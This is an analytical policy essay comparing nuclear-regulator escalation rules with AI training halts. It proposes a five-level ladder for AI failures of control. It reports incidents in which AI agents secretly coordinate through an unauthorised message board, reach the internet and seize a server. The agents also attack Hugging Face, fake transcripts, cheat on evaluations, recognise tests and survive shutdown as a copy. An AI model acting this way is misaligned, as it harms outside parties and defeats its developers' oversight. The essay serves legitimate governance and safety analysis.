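OpenAI has since argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It hopes to develop this documentation into a "safety case", an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The company admits that it cannot yet make such a case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new properties emerge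 as models become more capable.

By November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before release. It also trained its most advanced models without live internet access. Under a halt threshold, work continues until someone shows that a model has crossed it. The reviews instead require the people who want to advance a model to show that it is ready, though the company still decides whether they have done so.

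### A proposed limit on capability

In late November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before their models passed each defined capability limit. At the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor how the models work. The industry could raise the limits as safety techniques improved.

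OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. This would give AI a numerical threshold somewhat like the NRC's performance indicators. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that different developers' perplexity values are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them, whereas the NRC can count a reactor's unplanned shutdowns without trusting the licensee's software.

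OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play. It said it wants common standards because it lost time to its competitors during its September pause, without knowing whether they applied comparable rules. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pledge in February, but OpenAI proposes to solve the problem with limits that bind everyone. A few hours before OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented his own proposals for laws on the pace of development.

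### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. The Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. These providers must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Crossing this fixed threshold triggers these duties but does not halt a model's development or use.

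| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | To check whether a provider complies with the Act |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where "necessary and appropriate" |
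| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | If it breaks the rules or ignores such a request, intentionally or through negligence |

A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation of a model by alerting the European Commission to a specific risk. The Commission's AI Office carries out the evaluation, or the Commission may appoint independent experts to do so. Before requesting measures under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding, which makes it stronger than the NRC's confirmatory action letters.

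These powers form a natural sequence, from asking questions to removing a model from the market. Unlike the Action Matrix, however, the Act has no columns, and no number of violations leads automatically to a particular response. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 does not repeat this condition for restricting or recalling a model, so in principle the Commission could skip the milder measure, although EU law's general requirement of proportionality would make that hard to defend for a minor fault.

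If the European Commission found that a model on sale in Europe could carry out large cyberattacks for its users, it could ask the provider to add safeguards, limit the model to approved customers or withdraw it. The AI Act does not specify in advance which of these the Commission would choose, or what the provider would have to prove before putting the model back on sale.

The Commission also has limited reach before a model goes on the market, because the Act generally excludes research, testing and development up to that point. The July and September incidents at OpenAI both happened during internal work, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it. The Commission can restrict the sale of a dangerous model more easily than it can stop a dangerous training run.

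### American law and the White House accord

Six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore an auditor's warning without breaking the law, though it would risk embarrassment.

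Illinois instead requires audits of AI developers by state law, through SB 315, and a company can't withdraw from a statute as it could from the accord. But even a compulsory audit doesn't give the auditor the power to halt development. An auditor can establish whether a company follows its procedures, but someone else has to decide whether a failure is serious enough to stop the work.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI (2026) wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to explain how its practices fit that law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Such a law can make a company's own promises legally binding, at least until the company changes them.

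In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state still has to prove these allegations, and a lawsuit will usually be too slow to stop a training run that is going wrong.

### Evaluators inside the companies

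Outside evaluators could make the companies' own decisions easier to check. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026).

By November OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase:

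- Apollo Research will study whether models, including some unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest RL run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI carries out after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings.

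Depending on the evaluation, they can access unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. In some ways they resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, who also see work in progress. Access during training matters because a review just before release would have come too late for the July and September incidents.

OpenAI acknowledges that the programme also serves its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro describes what the evaluators may see and publish, but does not mention any right to stop the work. METR could tell the company, and perhaps the public, if it concluded that OpenAI could not adequately monitor its largest training run, but OpenAI would still decide whether to pause.

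## Fixed escalation rules compared with case-by-case AI halts

AI developers decided most of their halts in 2026 case by case. Fixed escalation rules like the Action Matrix would settle more of these decisions in advance, but this helps only if whoever writes the rules can foresee roughly what will go wrong.

### Rules, standards and graded enforcement

Legal theorists distinguish between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) separates them by timing: lawmakers set a rule's content before people act, while a court or official sets a standard's content afterwards. The NRC's scram indicator is a rule, because a value just above 3 is White regardless of anyone's opinion of the plant. The Column 5 test, whether a licensee "can or will" protect the public, is a standard.

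Rules take more work to write than standards, because drafters have to study cases that may never come up, but less work to apply, because nobody has to work out the answer each time. Rules therefore make most sense where similar cases come up often. People can also look up a rule and adjust what they do. But a simple rule covers some harmless conduct and misses some harmful conduct.

Fixed rules suit reactors because similar plants have had similar problems with pumps, valves and scrams for decades. They seem to suit AI less, since it has only a few developers and new models every few months, but some AI failures already recur. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks using tools) acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments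 or faked results. Developers have seen enough escapes from test environments to write a rule about them, though they can't do the same for failures nobody has imagined.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave an influential answer in 1992 to the question of how severe a regulator's response should be. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes it as a pyramid of sanctions, in which the regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion and keeps coercion as a last resort. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* calls the ideal regulator a "Benign Big Gun", which can speak softly because it has a big stick and a range of smaller ones. GAO found in 1997 that the NRC had little between fines that licensees could absorb and shutdowns that it was reluctant to order. Columns 2 to 4 of the Action Matrix fill that gap with intermediate responses.

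The matrix still differs from the pyramid, and *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) warns that not every form of escalation follows Ayres and Braithwaite's model. In their model, the regulator responds to how a company behaves and forgives one that cooperates. The NRC responds mostly to risk, so even a cooperative licensee goes to Column 4 if it has a Red finding.

The evidence for the pyramid comes from other fields. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* cites work on corporate crime and disclosure rules, which supports the general idea more than any design for AI. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* abandons the "big gun" as a general theory because a violent fringe makes peaceful resistance movements less effective. That finding concerns political uprisings and hardly counts against a power to suspend a licence.

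The best-known form of advance rule for AI is the if-then commitment. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains that these commitments aim to prepare for dangerous capabilities without unnecessarily slowing development before they appear. In its formulation, if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place or delay deployment.

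An if-then commitment grades how dangerous a system could be, whereas the Action Matrix grades how well a company runs a system already known to be dangerous. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why AI may need both. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July while the attack was developing, rates GPT-5.6 High in cybersecurity, which requires safeguards but not a halt. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, but one of the GPT-5.6 models also took part. GPT-5.6's capability rating may have been correct, but OpenAI failed to control its models, and its framework had no threshold for that failure.

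### The case for a ladder

Published escalation rules let developers plan, because they would know which failures lead to a pause, what they must do to end it, and that their competitors faced the same rules. OpenAI complained that it lacked this assurance during its September pause. But people adapt to predictable triggers in unintended ways. If a pause depends on a test score, a developer has a reason to keep the score just under the limit.

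Fixed escalation rules can also add up warnings that look harmless one at a time. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access about six weeks before the attack. But the rules can count only what somebody reports to the people who apply them. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not know about the message board. Similarly, the signs of corrosion at Davis-Besse never became findings.

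Fixed triggers also help people resist pressure. An employee who wants to stop an expensive run would otherwise have to make the case for stopping, but a trigger requires whoever wants to continue to justify an exception. The argument may move to the grading, though, as it sometimes does with NRC colours. Something similar may be happening at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Because the range is so wide, a company that wanted to continue could dispute whether it had crossed any threshold near 2 times.

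The NRC publishes each plant's Action Matrix column, which gives outsiders something specific to ask about. By contrast, the public learned of OpenAI's October restart three weeks late. But a published level is less useful if outsiders can't check it. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed from the published study most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers speed up. An escalation system for AI would need a way to let a regulator see such evidence even when competitors can't.

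### The case for discretion

Discretion is most valuable when something unexpected happens, but a fixed rule can also cover unexpected methods if it is written about the boundary being crossed. OpenAI had no rule about agents leaving notes for each other on a software server, because it had not expected this. A rule triggered when a model reaches the internet without permission would have covered the events of May, whatever method the agents used. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI plans triggers of this kind for attempts to get round boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents and the bypassing of other companies' security.

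Fixed rules can be fast. A reactor's technical specifications are set in advance and can require a shutdown within hours. The NRC allows 255 days to settle the colour of an inspection finding, but that time goes on risk analysis and hearing the licensee, and a rule can do without either. Discretion can also be fast, since a manager can stop a run on a hunch, but at OpenAI it was slow. The agents left their first note on 12 May, and the company stopped the cyber test behind the attack on 20 July, 69 days later.

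A vague standard gives a developer no exact line to stay just below, which is another argument for discretion. But a developer that knows its own systems better than the regulator can also game a vague standard, by arguing that each precaution it skipped was unreasonable. Models can also tamper with the evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents had faked parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. Both a ladder that counts events in logs and an official who decides case by case would need logs that the models can't alter.

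### Which parts of the matrix have an AI counterpart

| Part | Reactors | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured inputs | Inspection findings and quarterly indicators | Capability tests, automated monitoring and incident reports, mostly from the developer |
| Calibrated thresholds | Colours tied to core damage frequency for many findings | Mostly verbal thresholds, with no accepted risk model behind them |
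| Inspectors with access | At least two residents at every site | Evaluators who work there by agreement with the company |
| Graded responses | Five columns with set inspections | Safeguards and pauses that developers choose, and EU powers without a fixed sequence |
| Legal power to stop | The NRC can suspend the licence | The EU can restrict models on the market, but has little reach over internal work |

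Governments could pass laws to create the powers in the last row and give inspectors a right of entry, but they can't create a risk model by passing a law. Nuclear analysts agree on what core damage is and can trace how a failed pump makes it more likely. AI researchers have no agreed equivalent for a model that escapes its test environment, so the colour bands of an AI ladder would depend largely on judgement.

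### What AI tests can measure

One number that a ladder could use is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR measures length by how long a human expert needs. It then fits a curve to the model's results, roughly of this form:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. To estimate h, METR needs enough tasks that are shorter than h and enough that are longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, only 31 of which take people 8 hours or more. METR warned on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that results above 16 hours were unreliable with this set.

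Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
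| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If a ladder required a pause at 24 hours, the scoring choice would determine whether this model had to be paused. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That judgement was reasonable, but it was not a measurement that could trigger a halt automatically.

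Wide bands would help with ordinary error, since METR's range for its standard method spans a factor of eight and the NRC's middle colours each span a factor of ten. But the estimate changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on how cheating is scored. Among the smaller errors, one approach in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks may have inflated leading models' horizons. Correcting for this could cut them by about 30 percent, though the true correction could be anywhere from nothing to 60 percent. METR (2026) also notes that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, so no single figure describes a model's abilities.

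METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where success depends on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The full title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. If he is right, escalation rules based on benchmarks could stop developers too early.

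The opposite mistake is also possible, because models can recognise tests. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation it was in. METR took some comfort from the model's open misbehaviour, because it showed that OpenAI could detect such behaviour, and said it might worry more about a later model that behaved much better. A clean record could mean that the developer has fixed the problem or that the model has learned to hide it. METR added that a pre-release test cannot distinguish between the two without deep access to the company's systems. The NRC doesn't have this problem with a cooling pump, because a pump cannot detect an inspection and change how it runs.

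These problems affect capability tests more than records of what a model has done. An agent either reached the internet without permission or it didn't. Someone still has to detect the event and judge how serious it was, but no one has to estimate how long a human expert would have taken to do the same task. Incidents are therefore a better basis than capability scores for a rule that stops work automatically, although such a rule can't prevent the first failure.

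### Inspectors who need an invitation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They received more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' work and about 70,000 messages and files from the message board. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, excluded its own response from the scope and could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

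They also disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their findings. An NRC resident inspector has less reason to worry about this, because a licensee can't decline to have one. In a LessWrong discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a commenter blamed OpenAI for the terms and suggested a law that would require outside investigation once an incident is severe enough, with access like that of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Such a law would address the cause of the problem, because evaluators can't be independent, however careful they are, while their access depends on a company's consent.

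### How fast a ladder must move, and what a stop removes

The time horizon METR measures has doubled roughly every four months for recent models. At that pace it grows tenfold in about 13 months, so models would cross a band as wide as the NRC's roughly once a year. A regulator that graded capability every quarter might keep up with that growth, but it would be too slow to respond to an incident. OpenAI's agents regained access to the internet on 8 July, ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and finished the intrusion by 13 July. At the NRC's target pace, the grade for an event on 13 July could arrive in late March of the following year.

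An escalation ladder for AI would therefore have to work on two timescales. Automatic rules would stop individual runs within minutes or hours, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule is meant to do. The ladder's levels would be based on months of evidence about whether the developer keeps its models under control.

Even a fast stop may not remove the hazard. When operators shut down a reactor, they still have to cool the fuel, but the danger stays at one site. A stopped AI model can leave behind material that other models can use. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found signing keys and code left by the earlier attackers and used them to regain administrator access. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found another copy still running. A rule that requires a developer to "stop" a model would have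 to cover its copies, its descendants and anything it has left on shared systems.

Stopping one developer also does little about dangers that come from a capability being widely available. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon. This is a strong objection to halting a single company over its model's capabilities, but a weak one when the company can't contain its own agents, because a competitor's progress doesn't make those agents safer.

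### A five-level ladder for AI

The ladder below is the author's own construction, and no regulator or developer uses it. It grades failures of control:

- White: a model crosses an internal boundary, for example by contacting agents that should be isolated from it or by reaching the internet without permission.
- Yellow: a model gains administrator control of a shared internal system, or uses someone else's credentials to change an outside system.
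- Red: a model breaks into the systems on which another organisation runs its service.

An attempt that the safeguards block has no colour. Each event counts from the day the developer learns of it.

| Level | Inputs | Response | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Developer logs blocked attempts and corrects faults | None needed |
| 2 | One White | Developer finds the cause and monitors all similar runs | Developer tests the repair |
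| 3 | Two Whites in 90 days, or one Yellow | Developer pauses runs that use the affected systems | Outside evaluators confirm the cause and the repair |
| 4 | Two Yellows, or one Red | Developer stops all work with the model and its descendants | Evaluators verify a restart checklist |
| 5 | Regulator lacks assurance that the developer can or will contain its models | Regulator orders all comparable work to stop | Regulator approves the restart |

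An input stays open until the developer meets the exit condition for its level. As in the Action Matrix, only the last level depends on a general judgement about the company.

The agents had been using Artifactory, a server OpenAI lets them fetch software packages from. The next table applies the ladder to what OpenAI knew at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | Ladder | What OpenAI did |
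|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Two Whites, Level 3 | Work continued |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network | Third White, still Level 3 | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory | One Yellow, still Level 3 | Took the server offline, repaired it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
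| 20 July | Its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack | One Red, Level 4 | Stopped the test, then stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July |

The ladder would have triggered a pause nearly eight weeks before OpenAI stopped the test. More importantly, OpenAI could not have resumed its cyber tests on 7 July unless outside evaluators had first confirmed the cause and the repair. The evaluators might still have missed the flaw that the agents exploited the next day, which was previously unknown and different from the earlier ones. But they would have had good reason to ask why agents were attacking the server. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, its own response was about as strong as Level 4, so its discretion failed mainly because OpenAI acted so late.

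The result depends on the thresholds. If Level 3 required three Whites instead of two, the pause would begin on 27 June. If Whites never added up, as in the NRC's matrix since May 2026, it would begin on 5 July with the Yellow. Under either rule, the tests would still be paused on 7 July. But if Whites never added up and control of an internal server also counted only as White, because no outsider had been harmed, OpenAI would be at Level 2. It could then resume testing, and the agents could attack Hugging Face just as they did.

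Grading would also cause disputes. OpenAI could have argued that the message board and the internet access in May were one problem, because both involved Artifactory. If the two counted as a single White, the pause would again start on 27 June.

A ladder is easier to design when the incident it should catch is already known, so this exercise doesn't show that a ladder written in 2025 would have worked. It also leaves out the disruption that false alarms would cause. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during one training run, so White events may be frequent. If they occurred every week, a rule requiring a pause after two of them could halt most research. The NRC had years of scram data to use when it set its limits, whereas developers have published few comparable figures on how often their models cross internal boundaries.

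Detection matters as much as the thresholds. The Red event began on 11 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July. The company says its current monitoring, which covers a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If so, better monitoring could have prevented the attack without an escalation ladder, provided that someone acted on the alert. When someone looked into an alert on 27 June, they decided against a stop.

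### Loosening the rules

The people who write escalation rules can loosen them when they become inconvenient. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that this has in effect already happened with AI. The post suggests that if people had written their triggers in 2020, they would have called for a pause once AI systems showed behaviour that looked deceptive or misaligned. Models have since shown such behaviour, and developers have carried on. The post proposes acting as if those commitments existed.

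This is a useful warning about how standards drift, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. A list written today is likely to include the triggers that models have met and leave out those that turned out to be irrelevant. Early rules may also be poor. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) favours releasing risk rules early and improving them through experience, which requires the freedom to change them.

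Who makes the change, and when, matters more. The NRC loosened its treatment of White findings in 2026, but licensees could not make that change themselves, and the Commissioners published their votes and objections. An AI regulator could also apply new thresholds only to later events, so that a developer already facing a pause would not escape it, and publish how recent cases would come out under the old and new thresholds. Neither step would prevent a bad change, but both would make its effect visible before anyone relied on it.

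### When a ladder delays a stop

A list of triggers can also lead people to think that anything short of a trigger is acceptable. At Millstone in 1993, regional managers rejected an inspector's advice to shut down because they saw no regulatory basis for it. OpenAI's on-call staff faced a different question in June 2026, but they too based their answer on whether a stop was "required". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this period as a series of missed warnings. Stopping the run for a day would have made sense simply because nobody understood what the agents were doing.

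Fixed escalation rules are especially likely to cause delay if a company has to move through the levels one at a time. The NRC partly avoids this because one Red finding moves a plant straight to Column 4, and the agency can order a shutdown from any column. It would need to do that if it again found operators asleep, as it did at Peach Bottom.

### A hybrid

A system for halting AI can use both approaches. Fixed rules would cover the early steps, where the failures are familiar and a wrong decision does little harm. If an agent reached the internet without permission, that run would stop automatically, and repeated failures would bring in outside evaluators. An official would keep an emergency power to stop any work at any level when the facts justify it.

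OpenAI is building part of such a system for itself. It plans severity levels with set responses, clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and eventually automatic shutdown for severe cases. These changes are sensible and address what went wrong in June. But the company would still define the levels, rate the events and decide when to resume.

Capability scores should have a smaller role in such a system. A high score is a good reason to require more tests, stronger security or outside evaluators, much as a White finding leads to an extra inspection, but the scores are too uncertain to justify stopping a developer automatically. If the evaluators then concluded that the safeguards were inadequate, the official could order a stop based on all the evidence.

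The emergency power is the hardest part to get right. Regulators hesitate to use drastic measures, as the NRC did in the 1990s, and no plant is confirmed to have been in Column 5. A short halt might be easier to order than an indefinite one. For example, the official could halt a training run for 14 days, with published reasons, and extend the halt only after a hearing. Two weeks would cost a developer much less than a long shutdown and give investigators time to find out what had happened. In July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model five days after linking its agents to the attack.

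With a short limit, the developer might wait for the order to expire. The official could prevent this by requiring the developer to show, before restarting, that it has found the cause, as the NRC does with a plant that an order keeps closed. An official might also use the power on weak evidence or to help a competitor. Published reasons and quick court review would limit such abuse, though a judge would face the same uncertain evidence.

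The fixed steps would make the emergency power easier to use because evaluators would already have recorded the earlier failures and the developer's response to them by the time an official considered an order. In Braithwaite's terms, developers would also take the lower sanctions more seriously because a stronger one could follow. To address the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack, the official would need authority over unreleased models, which the EU's AI Act largely leaves outside the European Commission's authority.
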